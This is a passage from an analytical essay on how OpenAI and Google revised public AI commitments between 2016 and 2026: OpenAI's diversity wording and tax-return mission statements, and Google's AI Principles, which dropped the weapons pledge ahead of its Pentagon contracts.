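OpenAI was also more open about this revision than about the Blueprint. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has a part headed "New and retired sections". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new texts similar in philosophy and in practice, but objected to OpenAI describing some of its cuts as removing guidance on style. Those cuts included the separate sections "Love humanity" and "Be curious", and Mowshowitz argues that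 loving humanity is not a matter of style.

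## Diversity wording at OpenAI and Google, early 2025

Within two weeks of publishing the Economic Blueprint without its line on political neutrality, OpenAI also replaced its web page on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) with one about "building dynamic teams". About a month later, Google reworded the page of a research team that studies, among other things, whether AI systems treat people fairly, removing the terms "marginalized communities", "underrepresented groups" and "equity". Neither company announced its edit. Both edits came soon after President Trump ordered the government to act against diversity programmes.

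DEI is a loose label. AIN's *OpenAI follows in the footsteps of Meta, Google, and Amazon* (2025) says it can include hiring and promotion policies, unconscious bias training and equal pay audits, all of which concern how an employer treats its staff and applicants. Google's research page used much of the same vocabulary, but it was mostly about how software treats its users and other people it affects.

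### The federal orders

Trump signed the order that mattered most to companies on 21 January 2025, the day after taking office. Morse (2025) explains in *How Donald Trump is upending DEI as we know it* that one of its targets was a 1965 executive order by President Lyndon Johnson. Johnson's order barred federal contractors from discriminating and required them to take affirmative action, which in practice included setting goals for hiring women and minorities. Trump revoked it and told contractors to certify that they ran no diversity programmes that broke anti-discrimination law, so hiring goals that had helped them comply with Johnson's order could now put their contracts at risk.

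Companies without federal contracts also had reason to worry. According to the law firm O'Melveny's *Sweeping Executive Order Targets DEI Initiatives in the Private and Public Sectors* (2025), the Attorney General had 120 days to identify the "most egregious and discriminatory DEI practitioners" and propose ways to stop them, including lawsuits. AIN reports that in February Attorney General Pam Bondi ordered the Justice Department to "investigate, eliminate, and penalize" illegal programmes at private companies and universities.

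The order targeted "illegal DEI" without defining the term, and it did not ban the word "diverse" from websites. But a company unsure whether its programmes were legal might still have wanted to avoid attention, and its website was an easy place for an investigator to start. AIN overstates the policy's effect when it describes Trump as "forcing" OpenAI to remove its page, since the same article notes that Apple and Costco had not yet changed their policies.

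### OpenAI's page

ABC News cited OpenAI's old diversity page on 22 January, and the new page was up by 27 January, so OpenAI made the switch in that window of about five days. *Tech Companies In Trump's Stargate AI Project Back DEI Programs* (Katsha, 2025) described the old page as current on 24 January, but it relied on ABC's report, so it doesn't narrow the window. TechCrunch noticed the change in February.

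On the day Trump signed the order, he also announced Stargate, a $500 billion project to build AI infrastructure for OpenAI. The announcement gave ABC a reason to look at OpenAI's page. Katsha writes that the government would use emergency declarations to speed up the project, and notes that OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle all still had statements supporting diversity on their websites. OpenAI's page had become an example of a company contradicting a president whose help it wanted. Given the timing, this is the most likely reason for the edit, but no one inside the company has publicly confirmed it.

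The old text, OpenAI's *What we believe*, has three paragraphs. In the first, OpenAI argues that developing AI for all of humanity requires knowing and respecting perspectives from "the full spectrum of humanity". In the second, it calls its investment in diversity, equity and inclusion "ongoing" and says that leadership supports it. In the third, it says that it "actively pursues technical work" to understand and reduce harmful biases that AI systems learn, and that it supports conferences and groups that do the same.

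In the passage AIN quotes from the new page, OpenAI says that ideas get stronger when people with "different backgrounds, experiences, and ways of thinking" test and debate them, and it encourages a culture in which people can challenge ideas. OpenAI still values differences between people, but it now ties them to the quality of its ideas rather than to building a technology that would affect everyone, as it did on the old page. "Ways of thinking" is close to "diversity of thought", a phrase OpenAI had cut from its careers page in 2023.

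The quoted passage has no equivalent of the old paragraph on biased AI systems. That paragraph was the most specific part of the old page and had little to do with hiring, so the federal order gave OpenAI no obvious reason to drop it. OpenAI may have removed it only because of the page's title, and the removal doesn't show that the company stopped working on the problem. Its October 2025 test of political bias measured partisan slant, so it is not a substitute for testing, for example, whether a model gives worse answers to people of one ethnicity.

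The old page committed OpenAI to little, since it set no targets and named no programmes. ABC 17 News' *OpenAI's technology is upending our everyday lives*, published shortly after Sam Altman returned as chief executive in late 2023, quoted the same commitment and pointed out that wealthy white men held every seat on OpenAI's board. Altman had said finding a board "of diverse perspectives" was extremely important, but the company gave no timetable. If OpenAI could publish this commitment with such a board, we can infer little from its deletion about whether the company's conduct changed.

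Capelouto (2025), in *Many US firms are standing by diversity efforts*, reported on 23 January that many companies were keeping their diversity efforts but dropping the term "DEI". OpenAI's edit fits that pattern, but outsiders can't check whether it kept the "wide range of initiatives" mentioned on the old page because they don't know what those initiatives were.

### What Google disclosed

Google had been more open about its hiring. In the first week of February 2025, it told staff by email that it was ending some of its diversity targets, and cited the new rules for federal contractors. Those rules affected Google directly because it sells cloud computing and other services to the government. Publicly, it also cited recent court decisions and executive orders.

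That same week Google's parent company, Alphabet, published an annual report that omitted a sentence from earlier years about its commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion. Investors and reporters read annual reports closely, so Alphabet could expect someone to compare it with the previous one. But like OpenAI's tax returns, the report gives only the current wording. Google acknowledged the change when Liedtke covered it for the Associated Press, so it was partly disclosed and better explained than most.

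Google had therefore given a reason for changing its staff policies, but it gave no separate reason for rewording the research page a few weeks later. Greenberg, in *Google Scraps DEI Language from Responsible AI Page*, reasonably infers that the two changes are connected, but Google's February explanation was about employment and an annual report. Rules on hiring by contractors do not obviously apply to how a research team describes its work on algorithms.

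Companies also had a reason to make such edits quietly, because both supporters and opponents of diversity programs could punish them. McDonald's announced in January 2025 that it would stop setting goals for representation, and according to The Washington Times (2025) it later faced a week-long boycott by an activist group. It responded that its "commitment to inclusion remains steadfast". By changing a few words on a research page without comment, Google could reduce the risk of government attention and avoid inviting a similar protest.

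### The Responsible AI page

Between 26 February and 6 March 2025, Google edited the page describing its Responsible AI and Human Centered Technology team, which develops methods for building AI responsibly. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' policies, published a comparison in which "diverse" had become "all", "varied" or "numerous".

The current text of Google Research's *Responsible AI* contains all three replacements, each in a place where "diverse" or "diversity" would fit. The earlier wording in the first two rows below is reconstructed from those replacements. The earlier wording in the third row is better supported, because a 2023 Google Research post about one of the team's groups uses almost the same phrase.

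| Current wording | Probable earlier wording |
|---|---|
| "Working alongside numerous collaborators" | Working alongside diverse collaborators |
| AI that is "transparent, fair, and useful to all communities" | AI that is transparent, fair and useful to diverse communities |
| "Embed varied cultural contexts and voices in AI development" | Embed "a diversity of cultural contexts and voices" in AI development |

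The third change loses almost nothing, because "varied" is a fair synonym for "diverse". "Numerous" changes the meaning more, since a team can have numerous collaborators who all come from the same place. Removing "marginalized communities" and "underrepresented groups" means readers can no longer tell from the page whom the team is most worried about. "All communities" does sound more generous than "diverse communities", and the team's stated aim that AI should have "a positive impact on everyone" is hard to object to.

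That matters in this field because an average can hide poor results for a smaller group. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 5% of words wrong for nine speakers in ten, and 25% wrong for the rest. Its overall error rate is 7%, which looks fine unless someone measures the smaller group separately. *Responsible AI at Google Research* (Çakmakli, 2024) describes the team's work on a similar problem, a project with Howard University to collect recordings of African-American English, a dialect that speech systems have often handled badly.

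"Underrepresented", which Google's editor removed, is a scientific term as well as a political one. In machine learning, it describes groups that have too few examples in the data used to train a model. Ira Ktena and colleagues used it this way in a 2024 paper in *Nature Medicine*. The paper is listed on a test copy of Google Research's *Responsible AI*, a separate page with the same title that covers the wider research area. They trained a model to generate artificial medical images, added these to the training data for groups with too few real ones, and found that diagnosis became more accurate for those groups. It would be hard to describe that research without the word or a close substitute.

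The edit was narrow. Google Research still lists fairness first among the team's areas of work, defined as preventing "unjust or prejudicial treatment of people" by algorithms. It still describes research on communities that AI has affected and includes "inclusive" among the qualities it wants in machine learning. The first featured publication is a 2020 paper, "Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness", which argues that researchers should stop treating race as a fixed attribute. The paper's prominent position suggests that the edit was not meant to hide the team's interest in race.

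All the dated papers on the page are from 2019 to 2022, so Google was not updating it often, and a routine refresh is unlikely. Someone apparently changed particular words on a neglected page and left the rest alone. This is better evidence of intent than OpenAI's 2023 edit to its core values, which removed every heading, including "Thoughtful". However, the intent seems to have been to avoid certain words rather than to redirect the team.

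### Did the research change?

The available publications suggest that Google's research on these subjects continued. The live version of Google Research's wider research page, also titled *Responsible AI*, lists papers from 2026. One describes how a global technology company and a Māori-led organisation that works to revive the Māori language overcame their differences and built technology that satisfied both. The team page used to describe much this kind of work with the word "diverse" and now uses "varied".

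Still, a few papers can't show whether Google is doing as much of this research as before. Papers often appear a year or more after the work begins, so some published in 2026 may come from projects that Google approved before the edit. The wider page also covers people outside the team. A better test would be to count the team's papers on fairness between groups for several years before and after March 2025, and check whether new projects had started.

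A 2023 Google Research post about the team's Impact Lab, which studies the social effects of AI, was still on Google's site in 2026. It describes a programme meant to "center knowledge about the experiences of historically marginalized or underrepresented groups", which repeats one phrase Google had removed from the team page and closely resembles another. The Council on Competitiveness' *Dr. Jamila Smith-Loud*, an undated biography of the lab's head, says the lab's work shapes how companies build and deploy AI "equitably". The lab may therefore have survived, but the biography could be older than the edit to the team page.

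The team's blog is less helpful. The posts listed in Google Research's *RAI-HCT Highlights* run through 2023, and Çakmakli's is from January 2024. If the series stopped before March 2025, the lack of posts after that date has nothing to do with the change in wording.

Staffing would be better evidence, since a company that has lost interest in a subject will usually stop paying people to work on it. *Lift as you lead*, a post on Google's blog, put the combined size of this team and a second one, Responsible Innovation, at more than 200 people (Jana, 2022). That figure is a useful baseline, but it covers two teams and predates the edit by three years, so even a much lower figure today would not show that cuts began in 2025.

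Google's donations provide clearer evidence of change. The company publishes a list of the organisations that receive its "most substantial contributions", and in early 2025 it removed more than 200. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog that is often critical of large technology companies, found in *Google's Disappearing DEI Groups* (2025) that this was the largest removal in at least five years and that groups working on diversity, equity and inclusion were the biggest category. The project concludes that Google sharply reduced its support. Removal from the list doesn't prove that the money stopped, because Google could have given a group less or chosen not to name it. But together with the end of some hiring targets, it suggests that Google changed more than its wording that winter.

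One critic of diversity programmes told The Washington Times that the wider corporate retreat was "more of a cosmetic change". That seems right about Google's research page but wrong about its hiring, where the company dropped its targets. For OpenAI, most of the public evidence is the new page, which is about equally consistent with the company ending its programmes and with it renaming them.

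## Google's AI Principles and the pledge on weapons, February 2025

On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the AI Principles it had published in 2018. The old principles listed four kinds of AI that Google would not build, including weapons. Google announced the new principles in a blog post but did not mention that it had dropped the list, so the change was partly disclosed.

### Project Maven and the 2018 list

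Google wrote the original principles after staff objected to Project Maven, a contract under which it supplied the Pentagon with AI that analysed drone footage. According to Digital Trends, more than 4,000 employees signed a letter against the project. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they told the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reported that dozens of workers then resigned. Google gave way and said it would not renew the contract. Pichai published the principles days later, according to Associated Press' *Google rules out using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2018).

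In the 2018 post, Google set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, and called them "concrete standards". It then listed the four exclusions, most of which had qualifications. Google ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm, but would accept a material risk if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". It ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", without naming the norms, and technologies whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

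The list did not rule out military work. Pichai wrote that Google would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. An army could also buy general-purpose products such as data storage, since their principal purpose is not to hurt anyone.

Kelleher's headline called the pledge vague, which is fair for the exclusions on harm and surveillance, but the principles as a whole were firm enough that Google lost business over them. Turner (2026) says in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that the principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract later in 2018. Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, resigned over a military contract, so the essay is a critic's account.

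A version of Google's *AI Principles* archived in 2024 also ends with the warning that "this list may evolve".

Google had also quietly edited its code of conduct for staff that spring. The code used to open with the motto "don't be evil" and repeat it several times. In late April or early May 2018, during the Maven protests, Google removed the phrase from the opening section and kept it only in the last line, which urges staff to speak up about anything they think isn't right. Olson, in *Google has made a dangerous U-turn on military artificial intelligence*, writes that the company replaced the motto in 2018 with "Do the right thing". But Google's parent company, Alphabet, had put "Do the right thing" in its own code in 2015, and Google never removed the old motto entirely. Within weeks of the edit, Google gave up Maven and adopted the strictest public rules on military AI it has ever had,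 so in the short run the deletion was not a sign that the company was becoming less scrupulous.

### What Google announced

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, signed Google's blog post of 4 February 2025. Much of the post covers other news, including an annual report on responsible AI and a revised safety framework. They explain under the heading "Updating AI Principles" that Google is revising its principles "to focus on three core tenets", and link to the full text. The post doesn't contain the words "weapons" or "surveillance".

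Google also put a dated note above Pichai's 2018 post saying that it had updated the principles and where to find the latest version. It left the four exclusions in the old post. Readers could therefore compare the two versions, but Google did not point out that the new version omitted the list. Donig's *A Vanishing Act* overstates the change when it says Google had removed its principles page, since Google put new text there and kept the old post online.

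Reporters spotted the omission the same day. Tiku and De Vynck (2025), in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, found the list in an archived copy from 30 January, so Google must have deleted it within the next five days. As with OpenAI's core values, accounts differ on who noticed first. TechCrunch credits Bloomberg, while Engadget's *Google now thinks it's OK to use AI for weapons and surveillance* credits The Washington Post.

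When asked for further explanation, Google referred the news agency AFP to the same blog post, according to Daily Sabah's *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance* (2025). Google also declined to answer The Washington Post's specific questions about weapons and surveillance.

Two weeks later, three US senators complained in a letter to Pichai that the post "made no reference to the removal of these long-standing commitments", and asked whether Google was developing anything that could be considered a weapon (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). They thought the closest the post came to the subject was a promise to pursue AI responsibly. Hassabis and Manyika came closer in another passage, where they wrote that Google would evaluate specific work by asking whether its benefits substantially outweighed its risks, and whether it needed custom development or relied on widely available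 technology. They named national security among the fields where such assessments mattered. A careful reader could infer that Google would now judge military work case by case, but not that it had previously ruled some of that work out.

### The text before and after

Google's *AI Principles* of 2025 has three headings: "Bold innovation", "Responsible development and deployment" and "Collaborative progress, together". The eleven bullet points under them all describe things Google does, and none names an application that Google will refuse to build.

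| What Google excluded in 2018 | Nearest wording in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm, with an exception where benefits substantially outweigh risks | Google develops AI where "the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" and uses safeguards "to mitigate unintended or harmful outcomes" |
| Weapons, and other technologies mainly meant to injure people or directly facilitate injury | None |
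| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | None, apart from a general commitment to "promoting privacy and security" |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Human oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with" user goals, social responsibility, international law and human rights |

The first exclusion remained almost intact because it had always depended on weighing benefits against risks. The fourth remained in a weaker form. In *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025), Human Rights Watch objects that Google does not explain how its products will "align with" human rights. The old wording was also easier to apply because someone could ask what a proposed product was for.

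Google kept much of the seven objectives too, though Donig describes it as recanting them. The new text still covers safety testing, privacy, human oversight, scientific rigour and unfair bias, but it leaves out some detail. In 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise to take particular care over characteristics such as race, gender, income and religious belief, and promised only to "avoid unfair bias". It made that cut about a month before it reworded its Responsible AI team's page.

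### Reasons and objections

Hassabis and Manyika explained the update by saying that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that governments and standards bodies had published common frameworks for it. They also cited a global competition for leadership in AI "within an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape". They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security".

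This last argument supports dropping a ban on weapons, if one accepts that democracies need better weapons and that Google is well placed to help. It does little to justify dropping the exclusion on surveillance, which covered only surveillance that broke international norms. The point about common frameworks doesn't help much either, because the framework Google says it uses for its annual report, from the US standards agency NIST, is a method for managing risk, not a list of things to refuse.

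In a later interview, which Turner quotes, Hassabis said that Google had updated its principles partly because the world had become more dangerous. But he also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental test had always been whether benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. Turner objects that a real principle binds a company in advance, so that its leaders can't argue it away when a tempting case comes up. The 2018 text mostly supports Turner. Google also weighed benefits against risks then, but its exclusion on weapons made no exception for those with large enough benefits. In 2025 Google kept the test but removed the weapons exclusion.

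Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Love, Solon and Alba in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (2025) that removing the weapons pledge erased the work of many people at Google. She said it also meant the company would "probably now work on deploying technology directly that can kill people". Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, called the removal a dangerous precedent in the organization's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025).

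Human Rights Watch was unsure how closely Google had followed the old principles, but noted that staff could at least cite them when they objected to a project. Losing that option hurts staff even if managers had often ignored the principles. An employee who thinks a project breaks a published rule is in a stronger position than one who thinks its risks outweigh its benefits, because managers can answer the second objection by saying that they weighed the risks and benefits differently.

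Some people outside Google welcomed the change, including Andrew Ng, who founded Google Brain, one of the company's earlier AI labs. He said he was "very glad" of it at a conference for start-ups run by military veterans, according to TechCrunch's *Andrew Ng is ‘very glad’ Google dropped its AI weapons pledge*.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, was "very disappointed" by the change. In an April 2025 interview that Turner quotes, Hinton speculated that Google feared the Trump administration would treat it badly if it refused to make weapons, but he said he had no inside information. Pichai had attended Trump's inauguration two weeks before the edit, which is consistent with Hinton's theory. The timing is about as consistent with the official explanation, and Google could have had both motives.

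### Military work before the edit

Google was selling to armed forces before it dropped the list. Donig points to a $9 billion Pentagon contract for cloud computing that Google shares with other technology companies. The Pentagon awarded it in December 2022, more than two years before the edit. Google also sold cloud services to the Israeli military, and TechCrunch notes that employees had protested both relationships. Google maintained that its AI was not used to harm people.

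These contracts did not plainly break the 2018 principles, because cloud computing has many uses and the weapons exclusion depended on a technology's principal purpose. Google had therefore found a way to do military business under the old text, which makes it harder to argue that it had to delete the list to work with the Pentagon at all.

### Military work after the edit

In July 2025, five months after the edit, the Pentagon gave contracts to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) described the work as developing AI for key national security missions. More detail emerged when The Intercept, a news site, sued for the records. According to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), each contract was worth up to $200 million, and the companies agreed to build prototypes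 that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff that ran on Google's Gemini models. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reports that daily users rose from 80,000 at launch to 1.5 million by June 2026. Google held the leading position on the platform for some time, since Grok and ChatGPT joined only at the end of August, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Google also supplied generative AI to the Department of Homeland Security, according to an official inventory of January 2026 that Turner cites.

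On 27 April 2026 Google went further and amended its Pentagon contract to cover classified work. A Pentagon official and the company confirmed the change to Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). The military may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires Google to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

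Legal experts said that the sentence on surveillance and weapons puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon (Nolan, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI thought the terms were more permissive than OpenAI's, though OpenAI had published only part of its contract. Google responded that it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

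Staff protested, as they had in 2018, but this time Google did not back down. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reported more than 560 signatures on a letter published hours before news of the deal broke, and Nolan later heard of about a thousand. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October in protest at Google's military contracts.

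Google entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, got through the first selection, and withdrew in February 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* attributes the withdrawal to an internal ethics review, although the records Turner quotes show that Google officially blamed a lack of resources. If the review was decisive, Google still refuses some work close to weapons, even without a public rule against it. But the 2018 list would have given Google a reason not to submit a proposal in the first place.

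### Did the text lead the business or follow it?

When Google changed its AI Principles in February 2025, it had held its large Pentagon cloud computing contract for two years and had managed to reconcile it with the list. The change came before military use of Google's own advanced AI models, by five months for the prototypes and almost fifteen months for classified work.

The order of events does not prove that the edit made the later contracts possible. The Pentagon hired three of Google's competitors on similar terms in the same month as Google, which suggests that its new demand for AI models set the timing. Without the edit, Google could still have argued that Gemini is a general-purpose tool whose principal purpose is not to injure anyone, as it had about its cloud services.

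That argument would have been much harder to make about the classified deal. Google cannot veto lawful uses, and some surveillance that is legal in the United States might well violate international norms. Under the 2018 list, Google would have had to secure binding limits or turn down the deal. Anthropic insisted on limits that year, and according to Nolan the Pentagon responded by ordering the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. By then Google had no published exclusion obliging it to take the same risk.

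Google's conduct is stronger evidence of a change in priorities than OpenAI's was for any of the edits described so far. In 2018 Google gave up Maven and a $10 billion bid, but in 2026 it accepted broader terms despite similar protests. The shift was probably gradual, since the cloud contracts show it began well before February 2025. Mitchell's prediction has only partly come true. Google has supplied models that the military could use in choosing targets, but there is no public evidence that it has built a weapon.

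The three-part text was still on Google's *Our AI Principles* page in December 2025, and the company continues to rely on it. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) reports that when the BBC asked about the resignations in October 2026, a Google spokesperson said the company reviews public-sector contracts for compliance with its AI Principles and acceptable use policy. Andreas Kirsch, another researcher who had just left Google DeepMind, told the BBC that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon used its AI. If Kirsch is right, Google can check a contract against its principles before signing but not how the military uses the models afterwards.

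## OpenAI's mission in its tax returns, 2016 to 2024

OpenAI reworded the mission statement in its tax returns five times over nine years, whereas Google dropped its list of exclusions in a single revision. Most of the attention has gone to the last change, when OpenAI cut the statement from 63 words to 13 and removed "safely".

ProPublica's *Openai Inc* lists a tax return for every year from 2016 to 2024, and Willison compared all nine. In its 2016 filing, OpenAI said its goal was to advance "digital intelligence" in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", unconstrained by a need to make a financial return. It said it wanted to help the world build safe AI and to spread the benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible. It also said it was building AI as part of a larger community and wanted to share its plans.

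The table shows OpenAI's later changes. OpenAI usually signs each return in November of the following year, so an edit in the return for 2018 may date from late 2019.

| Return for | Date | Words removed | Words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (same in 2019) | Signed 15 November 2019 | The sentence about "a larger community" and wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities" | None |
| 2020 | Signed 15 November 2021 | "as a whole", after "benefit humanity"; "We think" | "OpenAI believes" |
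| 2021 | Submitted 15 November 2022 | "advance digital intelligence"; "most likely to"; "help shape the 21st century"; "help the world build safe AI technology" | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence"; "a profound, positive impact on the world"; "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022 (same in 2023) | Due by 15 November 2023 | "the company's" | "safely", before "benefits humanity"; "(AI)"; "our" |
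| 2024 | Signed 17 November 2025 | "safely"; "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; the whole passage on deploying safe AI and distributing its benefits | "ensure that"; "artificial general intelligence"; "all of", before "humanity" |

### From sharing plans to building AI

OpenAI removed the sentence about openness first. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a data site's copy of the return for 2018, gives the signing date as 15 November 2019. By then OpenAI had added its for-profit arm.

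When OpenAI applied to the IRS for charitable status, it said it intended to make its research "freely available to the public" and did not plan to help develop commercial products, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. Its conduct later changed along with its wording. In its 2020 Form 990, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, OpenAI described offering its GPT-3 language model through a private test for developers it had approved. A spokesperson told ABC News that OpenAI now thought products, many of them free, were the best way to achieve its mission. That view is defensible, but it differs from the plan OpenAI gave the IRS.

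OpenAI also reduced the public access it offered to its documents. On Form 990, nonprofits state how they make their governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements available to the public. In its returns for 2018 and 2022, OpenAI answered that documents were "available upon request". In its return for 2024, it answered that none were available "except as required by law".

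The 2020 edit looks minor. Changing "We think" to "OpenAI believes" left a grammatical error, "OpenAI believes ... and want to help", which suggests that someone touched up the old text without much review. Dropping "as a whole" need not mean a retreat from serving everyone, because "humanity" already means everyone and OpenAI kept the line about distributing benefits evenly.

The 2021 rewrite changed much more. Intellispect, another site that copies data from tax returns, reproduces the new text in full. OpenAI had wanted to help the world build safe AI, but now it planned to build and deploy the technology itself. It also replaced "most likely to benefit humanity" with "benefits humanity", which Willison sees as more confident. With the older phrase, OpenAI admitted that it might be wrong about which path was best. OpenAI submitted this version on 15 November 2022, according to its *Related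 Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022), a schedule attached to the return. It launched ChatGPT two weeks later.

"Safely" first appeared in OpenAI's return for 2022. OpenAI had asked for an extension to 15 November 2023, so it presumably added the word in the year before that date. During the same year, it removed "Thoughtful", with its line about considering consequences, from its careers page. Someone who had seen only the careers page might have concluded that OpenAI cared less about caution that year, even though the change to the tax return suggested the opposite.

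### An earlier cut outside the mission line

Willison correctly found no change to the mission statement in the return for 2023, but OpenAI changed a related passage in the section of the form where nonprofits describe their work.

In its return for 2022, OpenAI said that its affiliated companies were legally bound to pursue its mission, including by following "uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit", and to do so "unencumbered by profit incentives". In its return for 2023, OpenAI kept the statement that the affiliates were legally bound to the mission but cut both phrases.

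Altman signed that return on 13 November 2024, a year before the one that dropped "safely". OpenAI was then raising money on terms that depended on a more conventional corporate structure, so it had a reason to stop describing its companies as unencumbered by profit. It may also have simply been shortening the text, since it rewrote much of the surrounding passage. OpenAI had started removing language about both safety and profit from its returns before the change that made the news.

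### Errors in the coverage

OpenAI's mission statement included the word "safely" in only two returns, for 2022 and 2023, not in every return before the one for 2024, as Gioino reports. However, all eight earlier statements included the phrase "safe AI", so the 2024 version is the first that doesn't mention safety.

OpenAI changed its mission statement five times, not six as Gioino's headline says. Gioino's list of the wordings and Willison's comparison both show six versions. The headline also calls "safely" a core value, but OpenAI lists its core values separately on its careers page.

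OpenAI's nonprofit should go on filing tax returns after the one for 2024, and these may contain later versions of the mission. The nonprofit still exists as the OpenAI Foundation, and Charity Navigator, which rates charities, lists it under section 501(c)(3), the usual category for US charities. Gioino mistakenly describes the 2024 return as the last in which OpenAI claimed tax-exempt status.

### How the 2024 wording came out

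Altman signed OpenAI's 2024 return on 17 November 2025, 20 days after the company completed its restructuring. The return covers a year in which OpenAI still had its old structure, but it uses the nonprofit's new name. The new mission statement probably also dates from 2025. OpenAI must have chosen it for the form after signing the previous return in November 2024.

The change is unlikely to have been an accident. According to the return, an audit committee of independent directors reviewed and approved it, and every board member received a copy before OpenAI filed it. The directors may not have discussed the mission statement, which takes up one line of a long form, but they had the chance to object.

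OpenAI described only one significant change to its governing documents in the same return, its new name. A change to the mission in those documents would have belonged there too, so OpenAI apparently did not regard the new mission statement as a change to its legal purpose.

About three months passed before the edit got much attention. Willison posted his comparison on 13 February 2026. Claims Journal, an insurance news site, republished an essay by Ebrahim on 17 February, and Gioino's article followed on 23 February. Gioino credits Ebrahim with noticing the change first. But Ebrahim wrote in the essay that the change had "largely gone unreported" outside "highly specialized outlets", which implies that someone had already written about it.

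### Ebrahim's argument

Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies how nonprofits answer to the public, notes that OpenAI dropped both "safely" and the phrase about financial return as it was turning into a business that needed far more money from investors (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, completed a $41 billion investment two months after the restructuring. By early February 2026 it was discussing another $30 billion, and Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft were considering up to $60 billion between them. A stock market listing would add to the pressure for profit. Ebrahim concludes that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products, and thinks this is especially worrying while the company faces lawsuits alleging psychological manipulation, wrongful death and assisted suicide.

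The second part of the argument is about accountability and doesn't depend on what OpenAI intended. Ebrahim acknowledges that the restructuring came with safeguards. A safety committee on the Foundation's board could stop a product release. The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group. On safety and security questions, the Group's directors must consider only the mission, not the company's finances. But Ebrahim argues that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety if the mission doesn't mention it. All but one of the directors also sat on both boards, so they would largely be overseeing themselves.

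Ebrahim then describes structures that might have served the public better. When Health Net, a nonprofit health insurer in California, became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators made it transfer 80% of its equity to a separate foundation, which then had majority control. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* is a for-profit newspaper owned by a nonprofit, the Lenfest Institute. A coalition of California nonprofits wanted OpenAI to hand all its assets to an independent charity. Ebrahim blames OpenAI's board for apparently abandoning its safety mission, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware for allowing this.

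Ebrahim says that by keeping a 26% stake, the nonprofit has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. That treats ownership and control as the same thing. The Foundation holds a minority of the shares, but by Ebrahim's own account it appoints the Group's whole board. In *Built to benefit everyone*, which announced the restructuring, OpenAI's board chair Taylor (2025) says that the nonprofit "remains in control". The overlap between the boards is a stronger objection, because it casts doubt on how independently the Foundation would use its control.

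The point about accountability is the most persuasive. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, says the most important concession the attorneys general obtained was the directors' duty to consider only the mission. The wording of the mission therefore has some practical effect. Suppose OpenAI's directors must decide whether to release a model that would speed up medical research but might also help someone build a weapon. If the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, they could argue that the expected benefits outweigh the risk. If the mission is to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", they would also have to argue that the release was safe. "Safely" is vague, and directors determined to release the model could probably get around it, but they would at least have to address safety.

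Ebrahim also wonders whether California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, knew that the mission no longer mentioned safety. Bonta had predicted that "safety will be prioritized". Altman signed the return after the agreement with California, so Bonta could not have seen the signed version before then. But the short mission sentence was public, and Taylor's announcement of 28 October gives it as "ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity". Bonta may not have known that OpenAI would also remove the longer statement from its tax return.

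### OpenAI's explanation

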